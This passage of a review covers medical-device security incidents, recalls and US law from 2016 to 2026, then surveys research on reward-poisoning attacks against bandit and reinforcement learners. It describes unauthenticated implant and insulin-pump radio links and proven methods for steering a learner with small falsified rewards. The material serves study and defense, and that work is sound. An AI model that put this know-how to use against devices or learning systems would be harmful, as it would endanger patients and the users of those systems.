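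If the signal remains doubtful, a pacemaker can ignore it and pace at a steady rate chosen by the medical staff. It can also limit its actions to a safe range or sound an alarm so that the patient can move away from the source. These responses protect the next action, but an adaptive controller would also have to keep the doubtful readings out of its settings or undo what it had already learned from them. The tests on implants and pumps measured missed pulses, shocks and minutes of wrong dosing, but not whether any settings had changed by the time the interference stopped.

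## 2016 to 2026: disclosures, recalls, patches and law

From 2016 onward, manufacturers and regulators had to deal with security flaws in devices that patients were already using. *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices* (Menon, 2026) counts 18 FDA cybersecurity notices between June 2013 and January 2025. Seven concern insulin pumps, heart implants, or equipment that communicates with those implants. Despite the paper's title, the notices describe weaknesses that someone could exploit, and the FDA reported no injuries or deaths from them.

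The seven notices deal with commands, software updates and radio links, and none covers false physical signals like those researchers aimed at implants and drop sensors. The notices still matter for closed loops because an attacker who can rewrite a controller's settings doesn't need to spoof its sensor.

By this time many researchers practiced coordinated disclosure, telling the manufacturer and the authorities about a flaw before the public so that they could prepare a remedy, although the best-known case of the period began without such advance notice.

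### A report from a short seller

In August 2016 the investment firm Muddy Waters claimed that attackers could reach St. Jude Medical's heart implants through Merlin@home, a bedside transmitter that sends an implant's data to the clinic. Muddy Waters was a short seller, so it stood to profit if St. Jude's share price fell. MedSec, the security company that found the weaknesses, took them to Muddy Waters instead of St. Jude and arranged to share the profits.

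*Experimental Security Analysis of Connected Pacemakers*, by Bour, Moe and Borgaonkar, summarizes the claims that an attacker could take over the transmitter, then use it to drain the implant's battery or pace the heart at a dangerous rate. Patients had about 260,000 of these transmitters at home. According to The Washington Times (2017), St. Jude contested the claims and sued for defamation.

Researchers at the University of Michigan, including Kevin Fu, repeated part of the work and called the evidence inconclusive, though they did not conclude that the implants were secure. Muddy Waters had presented error messages as proof that an attack had crashed an ICD. The Michigan team found that a working ICD shows the same messages when its leads are unconnected, as may happen on a test bench.

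The FDA's findings supported the general claim but did not settle the dispute over that demonstration. In January 2017 the agency warned that weaknesses in the transmitter could let an unauthorized person reprogram an implant, drain its battery, or cause wrong pacing or shocks. Abbott, which had just bought St. Jude, released a patch for the transmitter the same month. By then, patients had known about the possible danger for more than four months, with no way to fix it.

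### Patching an implant

Abbott could easily patch the transmitters remotely because they were already connected to the company, and the patch reached nearly all of those in use. The implants needed a separate update, which required a clinic visit.

BioSpace's *FDA Recalls 465,000 St. Jude Medical Pacemakers Over Hacking Fears* (2017) reprints the FDA's notice of August 29, 2017. "Recall" here meant a correction by means of an update, and the FDA advised against removing the pacemakers. After the update, any device trying to communicate with the pacemaker must first show that it is authorized. The ICD that Halperin and colleagues tested in 2008 had no such check.

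The update takes about three minutes, during which the pacemaker works in a backup mode at 67 beats per minute. St. Jude used its experience with earlier updates to estimate the rate of each risk. The last column of the table applies those rates to all 465,000 US pacemakers.

| Possible malfunction | Rate in earlier updates | Expected cases in 465,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Update incomplete, old software reloads | 0.161% | 749 |
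| Loss of the patient's programmed settings | 0.023% | 107 |
| Complete loss of function | 0.003% | 14 |

Fourteen pacemaker failures would be a serious harm from an update meant to prevent an attack that nobody had reported. The FDA therefore told doctors to consider each patient's circumstances at the next regular visit. For patients who depend on constant pacing, it suggested installing the update where staff could provide temporary pacing.

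In April 2018 Abbott extended the update to 11 families of defibrillators (Mulero, 2018, *Abbott Extends Cybersecurity Patch to Implantable Defibrillators*). It also made the devices vibrate if their batteries began to drain too quickly. The rapid drain was an accidental defect, and Cardiovascular Business' *Firmware upgrade fixes battery, cybersecurity issues with Abbott's ICDs, CRT-Ds* reports that it was linked to at least two deaths. Doctors could switch off radio communication in devices that could not accept the update.

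Abbott's *Clinical Update* (2019) reports the results of about 406,000 updates worldwide over two years. Complications followed 0.032% of them, or roughly 130. About 80 patients felt discomfort from the backup pacing, and around 16 needed further surgery. In the surgical cases involving ICDs, an existing hardware fault had kept the device from completing the update, and some devices remained stuck in backup mode. Abbott was preparing new programmer software to avoid this.

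The update was therefore safer than many patients may have feared, but by September 2019 Abbott estimated that only about 25% of its active devices had it. Doctors and patients had little reason to hurry, since no attack had harmed anyone and the update carried a small known risk.

### A false alarm from a security feature

The gap between the two updates also caused a problem. Medical Xpress' *Without appropriate technical updates, patients are at risk of inappropriate shocks* (2022) describes a woman who went to an emergency department after her Abbott ICD shocked her twice without warning symptoms. Her transmitter had the new software, but her ICD still had the old version.

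The radio link between the two had dropped and reconnected several times in a short period. The ICD's software classified this as a possible cyberattack and switched to backup mode, in which the ICD delivers a shock for any heart rhythm above 146 beats per minute. The patient had a history of atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm of the upper chambers, with heart rates over 150. Her doctors concluded that the ICD had most likely shocked her for this rhythm, which did not call for a shock.

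They restored her settings, installed the missing update and sent her home. Hers was the first reported case, but almost 75% of the affected Abbott ICDs had the same combination of new transmitter software and old implant software. The investigators recommended that doctors mention this risk when they discuss the update with patients.

Cárdenas and colleagues had checked that their industrial controller would remain safe if a false alarm made it switch to backup readings. The ICD case shows why that check matters, because backup settings that suit an average patient can be wrong for a particular one, and a fixed rule can ignore settings that a doctor chose deliberately for that patient.

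### Medtronic: one closed path and one open link

Medtronic's programmers for heart implants could download new software through a virtual private network (VPN). Menon explains that two programmer models did not verify the VPN connection before downloading. An unauthorized person could have used this weakness to alter how a programmer worked.

In October 2018 the FDA approved a change that blocked these programmers from Medtronic's download network. This closed the weakness without modifying any implants, but it made updates slower. Clinics could still get updates because Medtronic's representatives already delivered some by USB drive. If a device had only one update path, blocking it would also prevent future repairs.

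A flaw in the radio link was harder to fix. In March 2019 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published an advisory on Conexus, the system that connects many Medtronic ICDs with programmers and home monitors. According to CISA's *Medtronic Conexus Radio Frequency Telemetry Protocol (Update C)*, Conexus neither checks who is sending a message nor encrypts it. Someone near the patient could read and change the implant's memory while its radio was on. CISA rated this flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10.

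An attacker has fewer opportunities than that score might suggest. Outside the clinic, the implant turns its radio on only briefly, for scheduled transmissions and alerts. In the clinic, a session must be started over a separate short-range link. These limits reduce the time available for an attack, but they do not help the implant recognize an attacker.

Medtronic added monitoring for misuse of the link and developed patches that doctors install at regular visits. CISA first published its advisory in 2019 and last updated it in April 2021. By then patches existed for the Evera, Viva, Protecta and several other families, although three of the patches were available only in the United States. The list of patches did not include older families such as Concerto, Consulta, Secura and Virtuoso.

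Missing identity checks were common across the industry. Bour and colleagues cite a 2017 evaluation by Billy Rios and Jonathan Butts of pacemaker equipment from four major manufacturers. Rios and Butts found devices that did not authenticate one another and software without the digital signature that would let a device confirm that an update came from its manufacturer.

### Biotronik: from the home monitor to the pacemaker

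Marie Moe, a Norwegian security researcher, had lived with a Biotronik pacemaker for four years when she began studying the company's equipment in 2015. In mnemonic's *Uncovering vulnerabilities in pacemakers*, she describes how she and several students examined second-hand home monitors, which send pacemaker data to the manufacturer's servers.

Researchers found that a pacemaker monitor sent its login details without encryption, did not confirm that it had reached the genuine network, and stored its encryption keys where someone holding the device could recover them. Bour (2020), in *Security Testing of the Pacemaker Ecosystem*, says that an attacker could in principle intercept communication between the monitor and the servers, but that the attack was impractical and could not harm a patient. CISA rated the severity of the individual flaws between 4.3 and 4.6 out of 10.

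The group sent its report to Biotronik in October 2019. After discussions with the company and with US and German authorities, CISA published the findings in June 2020. Biotronik accepted that the flaws existed but said its design makes it impossible to send commands to an implant remotely. Moe was satisfied that her own pacemaker faced no immediate risk but remained unhappy with how the system protected her data.

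This limit on remote commands protects against the attack that Muddy Waters described, which depended on using a hijacked transmitter to command an implant. If a monitor can only receive data from the implant, an attacker who takes over the monitor can threaten privacy and the accuracy of what the doctor sees, but gains no direct control over pacing.

Two other students had studied Biotronik's programmers in 2018. They found that the programmers ran outdated software with known flaws, and that all programmers of the same type used the same encryption key for patient data. Biotronik replied that the students had tested a software version from February 2011, on a model it distributed between 2001 and 2012. The company said later updates had fixed the flaws that existed, and that clinics could now restrict who used a programmer by setting individual passwords.

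Work at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) has since moved from the surrounding equipment to the implant. Jørgenrud (2026) reports in *NTNU-studenter avslørte sikkerhetshull i pacemaker* that two master's students, Shayan Alinejad and Kristian Karlsen, gained control of the internal software of a pacemaker that surgeons had removed from Moe, and could run code of their choosing on it.

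The security blogger Denis Laskov (2026), in *Hacking a Biotronik cardiac pacemaker*, identifies the model as the Evia DR-T. According to his summary, the pacemaker did not authenticate changes to its settings or software, and the demonstrated attacks worked only from close range. The finding therefore does not contradict Biotronik's statement about remote commands.

The NTNU result weakens the reply about programmers, because a password on a programmer controls only who may use that machine. If the pacemaker accepts changes from any nearby sender, someone with different equipment can ignore the password. Halperin and colleagues found a similar gap in 2008, when a programmer's software guarded against a dangerous test shock but the ICD did not. The NTNU result comes from one pacemaker of an older model, so it doesn't show whether newer Biotronik implants have the same weakness. Laskov mentions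 no remedy.

### Insulin pumps: warning, replacing and pairing

Jay Radcliffe's next disclosure went more smoothly than his 2011 disclosure to Medtronic. In October 2016, when he was working at the security company Rapid7, he and the manufacturer Animas both announced that the OneTouch Ping insulin pump communicated with its handheld remote without encryption, so someone nearby might have been able to trigger a dose.

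Animas wrote to about 114,000 users in the United States and Canada. It considered the risk very low and did not replace the pumps. It told worried users they could turn off the remote, limit the size of doses, or set the pump to vibrate before delivering a dose. Turning off the remote closed the radio path, though users then had to operate the pump by hand. A dose limit capped the harm from a false command or a user's own mistake.

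Eight years after Radcliffe's talk, FDA's *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* (2019) announced a recall of Medtronic's older MiniMed 508 and Paradigm series pumps and advised patients to switch to better-protected models. A stranger nearby could change a pump's settings so that it delivered too much insulin or none, and Medtronic could not update the pumps. The American Hospital Association estimated that about 4,000 US patients were using them.

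CISA's *Medtronic MiniMed 508 and Paradigm Series Insulin Pumps* credits earlier work by Radcliffe and Barnaby Jack and newer research by Rios, Butts and Jesse Young. The pumps exchanged data with glucose meters, sensor transmitters and remotes without properly checking who was sending it. The weakness therefore affected readings as well as commands, although the FDA described only the danger to pump settings and insulin delivery.

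Replacement removes an insecure pump entirely and needs no surgery, because the pump sits outside the body. But some users wanted the vulnerability that the recall removed. Before many commercial automated insulin delivery (AID) systems existed, people with diabetes built their own by writing software that read a glucose sensor and sent commands to an older Medtronic pump. This worked because the pump accepted commands from unfamiliar senders.

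CISA advised patients not to connect third-party devices or use software that Medtronic had not authorized. For people with a home-built system, following this advice meant losing automatic control of their glucose. They had to weigh a benefit they saw every night against the risk of an attack that no patient had reported. A pump could serve both these patients and those without home-built systems if it accepted commands only from a controller its owner had authorized, but the old pumps could not be changed to do this.

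The next Medtronic notice, in September 2022, concerned the MiniMed 600 series, which included an early commercial AID system, the 670G. The exposure was much narrower because an unauthorized person had to be nearby while the user was pairing the pump with another component. The FDA knew of no harm. Users could reduce the risk by pairing in private and turning off remote dosing. A secure link after pairing gives little protection if an attacker can join during pairing, but a few minutes of pairing at home offer far fewer opportunities than a pump that accepts unauthorized connections at any time.

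In 2026, four students, Birgitte Jordal, Selma Henanger Jenker, Emilie Øynes Jørstad and Julia Kucharska, presented a study of another wireless pump in a talk called *Four Newbies Vs An Insulin Pump*. According to Laskov's *Hacking a wireless insulin pump in 4 steps* (2026), they analyzed the encryption of the Bluetooth link between the pump and its controller. They also tested whether someone could disrupt the link and whether the controller could tell a genuine pump from an impostor.

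Laskov lists these tests without their results, so the summary does not show how well the pump resisted attack. The question about impostors matters for any AID system because the controller uses the pump's delivery reports to estimate insulin on board.

### Comparing the remedies

A remedy's success depended partly on the flaw and partly on how many devices it could reach. The table compares the main remedies.

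| Remedy | Example | Effect on the weakness | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the device | MiniMed 508 and Paradigm, 2019 | Removes it | Practical for pumps, but implants would need surgery |
| Patch equipment remotely | Merlin@home, 2017 | Fixes the transmitter in nearly every home | Leaves the implant's own software unchanged |
| Require authorization in the implant | Abbott pacemakers and ICDs, 2017 to 2018 | Blocks unauthorized senders | Only about a quarter of devices updated by 2019 |
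| Close an update path | Medtronic programmers, 2018 | Removes the exposed download route | Needs another way to deliver updates |
| Disable a feature or change habits | Animas, 2016, and MiniMed 600, 2022 | Reduces exposure | Depends on each user acting |

Authorization inside the implant offers the best protection against unwanted commands, because it works whatever equipment the sender uses. Abbott's experience suggests that manufacturers should build it in from the start, since adding it later was technically safe in the great majority of cases but left most patients without it. None of these remedies would prevent light, sound or electrical interference from causing false sensor readings.

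### What US law now requires

Until 2023 the FDA could recommend security measures and judge them as part of a device's overall safety, but the law had no provision specifically on the cybersecurity of new devices. Congress added one, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, through the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2023. It covers applications that manufacturers have submitted since March 29, 2023.

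Section 524B covers "cyber devices". These contain software from the manufacturer, can connect to the internet, and have features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. The FDA interprets the ability to connect broadly enough to include short-range radio links. A manufacturer that wants to sell such a device has to:

- submit a plan to monitor and address security flaws after the device goes on sale, including a procedure for coordinated disclosure
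- maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and its related systems are secure
- provide updates on a regular schedule for known, unacceptable flaws, and as soon as possible for critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks
- list the device's software components, including commercial and open-source ones

Several of these duties address failures in the earlier cases. A manufacturer can no longer plan to sell a new connected pump that it can't repair, like Medtronic's recalled MiniMeds. The disclosure procedure gives researchers a place to report a flaw, although they can still take it to investors instead. A component list helps a manufacturer identify which of its products contain a newly discovered flaw in third-party software.

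The law cannot make patients accept an update, and it does not require manufacturers to redesign devices they already sell. If a manufacturer later needs FDA approval to change an older device, section 524B can cover that application. Heart implants often last about ten years, so models designed before the law will remain in patients well into the 2030s.

In February, the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), which explains how to meet these duties, replaced a version from June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026), the FDA classified the revision as minor. The revision replaced references to the agency's old manufacturing rules with references to ISO 13485, an international standard for medical device quality management that US rules now incorporate. This made cybersecurity more explicitly part of a manufacturer's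 ordinary quality system but left the main security expectations unchanged.

Those expectations include threat modeling, which means working out who might attack a device and how. The FDA also recommends authentication, encryption, a design that allows prompt patches, and penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into the device. The guidance does not prescribe particular technical measures.

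A thorough threat model could include false signals at the sensor, since researchers have demonstrated them on real devices. Authentication and encryption would not detect such signals. Protection against sensor spoofing under the guidance therefore depends on what each manufacturer includes in its threat model and what FDA reviewers accept. Separate FDA rules cover algorithms that change after approval.

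### The harm record

No FDA notice in Menon's review reports an injury or death from an attack. The research since then, including the NTNU work on an explanted pacemaker, harmed no patients either. Accidental faults in diabetes devices, however, have reportedly harmed patients.

| Cause | Serious injuries reported | Deaths reported | Date of count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks, across 18 FDA cybersecurity notices | None | None | January 2025 |
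| FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors reading too low | 860 | 7 | January 7, 2026 |
| Fault in certain Omnipod 5 pods | 476 | None | April 17, 2026 |
| False blockage alarms in Tandem Mobi pumps | 1,248 | None | October 28, 2026 |

The sensor recall shows how plausible false readings can affect treatment when they persist. Some of Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3 and 3 Plus CGM sensors reported glucose levels below the true value. FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* explains that these false low readings, over an extended period, could lead people to eat too many carbohydrates or to skip or delay insulin.

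When Abbott announced the problem in November 2025, it had received reports of 736 severe events and seven deaths. MedTech Dive reports that 57 of those events and none of the deaths occurred in the United States, where the correction covered about 3 million sensors. Abbott traced the fault to one production line. By January 2026, the number of serious injuries had risen to 860, and the number of deaths was still seven.

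The false reading in the Tandem Mobi pumps arose inside the pump itself. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) reports that the pump could falsely detect a blockage in insulin flow. The pump then stopped delivery until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted treatment. Stopping is sensible when the blockage is real, but repeated false alarms could leave a person without enough insulin. Tandem told customers to stop using certain pumps and sent updated instructions for the rest.

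Tandem had also begun a recall in February 2025 over a fault closer to the control algorithm. FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) concerns software that could misread the glucose trend after a gap in sensor data, even if the readings before and after the gap were correct, and deliver the wrong amount of insulin.

These figures count reports that manufacturers associated with a fault, but the fault may not have caused every injury. The devices also differ in how many people use them and for how long, so the totals do not give comparable rates. Even so, accidental faults have caused far more known harm than attacks. A hospital or manufacturer with limited resources has good reason to fix common sensor errors before defending against a rare and sophisticated adversary. Some measures help with both, such as comparing a reading with an independent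 measurement or limiting how far a controller can act on doubtful data.

The absence of reported attacks has some weight as evidence, because millions of people have used vulnerable devices for years. But an attack could look like a malfunction. The ICD that shocked the woman in the 2022 case recorded no electrocardiogram during the shocks because it was in backup mode. Her doctors reconstructed the likely cause from the device's connection history and her medical record. If someone had caused similar shocks deliberately, investigators would have needed evidence of who had been communicating with the device, and many older implants could not identify the sender.

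The FDA's count for the Libre sensors does not separate people who used AID from those who chose their own doses, so the recall data do not show how much of the harm came through automatic control. In an AID system that learns from past doses, weeks of low readings could also lower the background rate. A new sensor would correct the next reading, but the learned rate would recover only as new doses replaced the old ones in the system's history.

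## 2018 to 2023: steering a learner with false rewards

Between 2018 and 2023, machine-learning researchers worked out how much an adversary must alter an online learner's rewards to control its choices. For standard learners, the required change is very small, provided the adversary can see every choice and change the reward that follows. The first proofs were for bandits, and later ones covered learners that move between many situations. All the experiments were simulations.

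### How a bandit learner chooses

Suppose a news site has two headlines for the same article and scores each visit by the share of the article the visitor reads. Headline A averages 0.5 and headline B averages 0.4, but individual scores typically vary by about 0.1. The learner doesn't know either average.

An epsilon-greedy learner first tries each headline once. After that, it usually chooses the one with the higher average so far, but with a small probability ε it chooses at random, in case the early results were misleading. Designers often shrink ε over time. If ε is 1/t in round t, the learner makes only about eight random choices in the first 10,000 rounds, split about evenly between the two headlines.

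The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule uses no randomness. It gives each option a bonus for having been tried rarely and chooses the option with the highest total. In the version studied by Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, the total is

average so far + 3σ √(log t / N)

where N is the number of times the learner has tried the option and σ measures the noise in the rewards. Suppose that after 100 rounds the learner has tried A 90 times and B 10 times, and both averages are accurate. A's total is about 0.57 and B's is about 0.60, so the learner chooses B. After about five more trials, B's bonus has shrunk enough for the learner to return to A.

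Regret is the reward a learner loses by not always choosing the best option. Here each choice of B loses 0.1 on average, so choosing B 50 times gives a regret of 5. Good bandit learners keep their regret proportional to log T, where T is the number of rounds. To do this, they must choose inferior options only about log T times.

The cost of an attack, which a corruption budget caps, is the sum of all the alterations, counting increases and decreases alike.

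### A cost that grows with the logarithm of time

Jun and colleagues place the adversary between the learner and the source of its rewards. In each round the adversary sees the learner's choice and the true reward, and can then change that reward by any amount. The adversary knows the learner's algorithm and the noise level but not each option's true average reward. It tries to make the learner choose an inferior target option, such as headline B, so often that the share of other choices shrinks toward zero as the number of rounds, T, grows.

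They proved that an adversary can do this to both learners with high probability. Against epsilon-greedy, the cost grows no faster than

(Δ₁ + … + Δₖ) log T + σ k √(log T)

apart from constants and still smaller factors. Here k is the number of options and Δᵢ is the amount by which option i's true average exceeds the target's. The bound for UCB has log T in both terms.

The attack requires little total change to the rewards because a learner rarely returns to an option that looks poor. Once A looks worse than B, the learner chooses A only about log T times in T rounds, and the adversary has to alter rewards only in those rounds. In the other rounds, the learner receives B's genuine rewards. Increasing T from 10,000 to 100 million doubles log T, so an attack that lasts 10,000 times as long requires only about twice as much total change.

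Making B look better would require far more manipulation. To succeed, an adversary would have to raise the reward in almost every round, so the total change to the rewards would grow in proportion to T. The smaller attack therefore depends on being able to lower the rewards of the target's competitors.

In simulations with two options, the attack reversed the learners' behavior. With the same gap and noise as in the headline example, epsilon-greedy chose the inferior option in 6 of 10,000 rounds without an attack and in 9,994 with one. UCB chose it in 156 of 10 million rounds without an attack and in all but two with one. The epsilon-greedy result is close to what we would expect from its exploration schedule, with one initial trial and about four random choices of whichever option looks worse.

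Against UCB, much of the total change to the rewards came from large alterations near the start. Jun and colleagues acknowledge that they put no limit on the size of an alteration and that applications with bounded rewards need a new analysis. If a reward can only be a click or no click, a system could automatically reject any other value.

### Adversaries who know less or spend less

Liu and Shroff (2019) proved in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* that hiding its choice of algorithm gives a company little protection. Their attack works against any bandit learner whose regret grows as log T, and the total change it makes to the rewards also grows as log T. In simulations, it had to change the rewards slightly more than the attack tailored to epsilon-greedy and much more than the one tailored to UCB.

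Liu and Shroff concluded that no good bandit algorithm could be immune to such an adversary. Other researchers had already designed learners that withstand altered rewards, but they assumed an adversary who had to decide how to alter every option's reward before the learner chose. An adversary who acts after the choice needs to alter only the reward of the option the learner picked.

They also studied learners that collect rewards all day and update overnight. Here the adversary edits the stored rewards once, just before the update, and does need to know the algorithm. In 1,000 simulated attacks on each of three learners, with five options and 1,000 stored rewards, every attack made the learner very likely to choose the worst option next. Measured by the square root of the summed squares, the alterations were under 10% of the size of the original rewards for epsilon-greedy, 2% for UCB and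 5% for Thompson sampling, a popular randomized method.

An attacker can mislead UCB with even smaller changes to its rewards than the first results suggested. In *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, Zuo (2020) proved that changes totaling order √(log T) over T rounds are enough, even if the attacker does not know T in advance. Jun and colleagues had reached a similar total only for a known T. Zuo also proved the first lower bound, which shows that no attack on UCB can succeed with a much smaller total.

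An attack on epsilon-greedy, by contrast, requires a total change to the rewards that grows at least as fast as log T. Epsilon-greedy keeps choosing the better option at random, however low its recorded rewards, and each choice produces a new reward that the adversary has to falsify. UCB returns to that option only when its exploration bonus has grown enough to outweigh a poor average, and the bonus grows very slowly. Zuo suggests that UCB may be the easiest popular algorithm to exploit, but the attack that requires less manipulation applies only to UCB.

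### Learners designed for hostile rewards

Some bandit learners do not assume that rewards follow a stable pattern. The best known, Exp3, keeps its choices partly random to limit its regret, which is the reward it loses compared with always choosing the best single option. Even when an adversary chooses the rewards, this regret grows only as √T over T rounds. One might therefore expect such a learner to resist false rewards.

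*Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (Ma and Zhou, 2023) showed that Exp3's regret guarantee does not protect it from false rewards, because the guarantee applies to the rewards it receives. If false rewards make the adversary's target option look best, keeping regret low means choosing that option, so the guarantee helps the adversary. Adversaries also need less manipulation to mislead better learners, because these learners abandon apparently poor options sooner.

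Even low regret on the true rewards may not prevent manipulation. Suppose two products differ by 0.001 in average reward. Always recommending the worse one over T = 1,000,000 rounds loses 1,000 in total reward, which equals √T and is therefore consistent with a regret guarantee of order √T. The seller of the worse product would gain a great deal, while the site's measured performance would barely change.

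Ma and Zhou restricted the adversary more than earlier work had. Altered losses, which are rewards with the sign reversed, must stay between 0 and 1, the same range as genuine ones. The adversary does not know the algorithm but does know how fast its regret grows. If the target's loss always stays some fixed distance below the maximum, an attack on Exp3 changes the losses by a total on the order of √T. Without that condition, the proven total is on the order of T^0.75. They also proved that any attack that works without knowing the algorithm must, in some cases, change the losses by a total of at least √T.

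The table shows how these rates grow, leaving out constants, which differ between the results.

| Rounds T | √(log T), UCB | log T, epsilon-greedy | √T, Exp3 in the easier case | T^0.75, Exp3 in general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.0 | 9.2 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 3.7 | 13.8 | 1,000 | 31,623 |
| 100 million | 4.3 | 18.4 | 10,000 | 1 million |

Exp3 is therefore much more expensive to mislead than UCB or epsilon-greedy, but the average cost per round still falls toward zero.

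The researchers then tested ExpRb, a version of Exp3 that tolerates corruption up to a limit chosen in advance. In each simulation of a million rounds, choosing the target always incurred a loss of 0.5, and choosing the other option incurred none. Without an attack, Exp3 chose the target in 1.5% of rounds.

| Learner | Budget it assumed | What the attack cost | Rounds spent on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
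| Exp3 | None | 14,500 | 98.5% |
| ExpRb | 1,000 | 17,300 | 98.3% |
| ExpRb | About 15,800 | 103,000 | 89.7% |
| ExpRb | About 251,000 | 368,000 | 63.2% |

In every ExpRb run, the attack exceeded the budget the learner had assumed, so ExpRb's guarantee did not apply. Assuming a larger budget still helped, because the attack then required more total manipulation and was less successful. But with either of the two larger budgets, ExpRb is no longer guaranteed to have regret as low as Exp3's, even without an attack. Ma and Zhou left open how to defend against an adversary whose only aim is to promote one option.

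### Learning over many states

A bandit faces the same choice in every round. In most reinforcement learning, an action also affects the situation, or state, in which the learner chooses next. The learner looks for a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state. A common method called Q-learning stores a value Q for each action a in each state s, which estimates the total reward that will follow. After each action it updates that value:

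Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α (r + γ × highest Q in the next state)

Here r is the reward, α sets the speed of learning, and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Each value depends on the values of the next state, so a false reward can also change the values of states that lead to the one where it occurred.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, limited each alteration to a maximum size δ. They proved that the learner is eventually safe if δ is small enough. Adding δ to every reward would raise every value by

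δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ / (1 − γ)

and no attack within the limit can move a value further than this in the long run, as long as the learner keeps trying every action and lowers α at a suitable rate. At worst, the adversary pushes the best action's value down by this amount and a rival's up by the same amount. The correct action therefore stays on top if

δ < (1 − γ) × gap / 2

where the gap is the smallest difference, in any state, between the values of the best action and the next best. With γ at 0.9, each alteration must be smaller than a twentieth of the gap. Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that good and bad actions are far apart. A designer can do this for an arbitrary score, but cannot make two treatments differ more in how well they work.

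The test environment was a corridor of five states with a reward at one end. The adversary wanted the learner to walk into the wall at the other end. The learner was provably safe from reward alterations smaller than 0.0069. Attacks succeeded when alterations of up to 0.1 were allowed, which was the smallest limit tested, so the lowest limit at which an attack can succeed may be anywhere between those two values.

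The researchers also compared two kinds of adversary. A non-adaptive one alters the reward for a given action in a given state by a fixed amount. An adaptive one also watches the learner's table of values and adjusts its alterations as the table changes. In large problems, the adaptive adversary succeeded far sooner because it could lead the learner to rarely visited states, while the non-adaptive one had to wait for the learner to reach them by chance. As the corridor grew, the time to success rose roughly exponentially for the best non-adaptive attack they found and linearly for the adaptive ones.

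In the five-state corridor, the learner was off target for 9,430 of 100,000 rounds under a non-adaptive attack limited to 0.2, but for only about 30 under an adaptive attack limited to 1. The adaptive attack's higher limit accounts for part of this difference. At a limit of 0.1, the best adaptive attacks were no better than the non-adaptive ones.

In *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) proved that an adversary can always make any chosen policy optimal by altering the rewards. This is consistent with the safety threshold because their adversary can alter each reward by any amount. The smallest change needed is larger when the target policy performs worse under the true rewards. They also considered an adversary who changes what happens after each action, for example by influencing supply and demand in a market that an inventory system serves.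 This attack is harder and may be impossible for some target policies.

Both 2020 papers assume that the adversary knows the environment, including how every action changes the state. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (2020) points out that this knowledge is hard to obtain in large environments. Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, removed the assumption by letting the adversary face a long series of learners in the same environment, such as personal assistants that each adapt to a user. The adversary uses the first learners to gather data and attacks the rest. With enough learners and enough time, it does nearly as well on average as an adversary who knew the environment from the start. The paper contains proofs but no experiments.

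Some problems resist small-budget attacks even when the learner has no special defense. Suppose a shop's learner can offer a discount of 5%, 10% or 15% and assumes that sales follow a straight line as the discount rises. No straight line is highest in the middle, so false rewards cannot make 10% look like the single best choice. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test for this kind of resistance in problems where rewards and state changes depend linearly on known features. If the test shows that a problem is resistant, an adversary needs a budget that grows in proportion to T to impose the chosen policy. The test also predicted which of several more complex simulated tasks would be hard to attack, although the proof does not extend to those tasks.

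### What the adversary has to see and change

The proofs differ most in what the adversary knows in advance.

| Work | Known in advance | Seen during the attack | What the adversary can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jun and colleagues | Algorithm and noise level | Every choice and true reward | Any reward, by any amount |
| Liu and Shroff, live attack | Noise level | Every choice and true reward | Any reward, by any amount |
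| Zuo | That the learner uses UCB, and the noise level | Every choice and true reward | Any reward, by any amount |
| Ma and Zhou | How fast regret grows | Every choice and true loss | Any loss, within the normal range |
| Zhang and colleagues | Environment and algorithm | Everything, including the learner's values | Any reward, up to a limit |
| Rakhsha and colleagues (2020) | Environment | States and actions | Any reward, or what follows an action |
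| Rakhsha and colleagues (2021) | That the learners are efficient, and the noise level | States, actions and true rewards | Any reward, by any amount |

Over time, researchers showed that the adversary needs little advance knowledge, but every attack in the table still requires access to all the feedback. Jun and colleagues argue that this is plausible in large commercial systems, where separate components choose an option, record the reward and update the learner. An intruder or employee who controls the link between them could see and change everything the proofs require. Someone with that access might find it easier to change the learner's choices directly, although small changes to rewards may attract less attention.

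The proofs apply less well to outside attackers, such as the seller in several of the papers who posts fake reviews or purchases. This seller can add false feedback but cannot edit what genuine customers report. A seller who can only praise their own product is also limited to the form of the attack in which the total manipulation required grows with every round. Bad reviews of competing products come closer to the form that requires less manipulation, but the seller would need to supply them whenever the learner tried a competitor.

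### Why false rewards cannot change a fixed policy

A fixed policy chooses its actions from the current state alone, so falsifying the reward has no effect on it. An adversary can still change its actions by falsifying the state it observes, just as a false glucose reading can change a fixed controller's output. Rakhsha and colleagues note in their 2021 paper that this kind of attack leaves the policy unchanged and stops affecting its actions when the false readings end.

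A learner's false record can last much longer. Suppose an adversary misleads the epsilon-greedy learner in the headline example for 10,000 rounds and then stops. With ε at 1/t, the learner makes on average only 0.7 random choices in the next 10,000 rounds, and half of those fall on B, so it will probably not try A even once. When it does try A, it averages the unaltered result with the altered ones, so one good result may not be enough to make it prefer A again. More exploration would speed up recovery but would lose more reward in normal operation.

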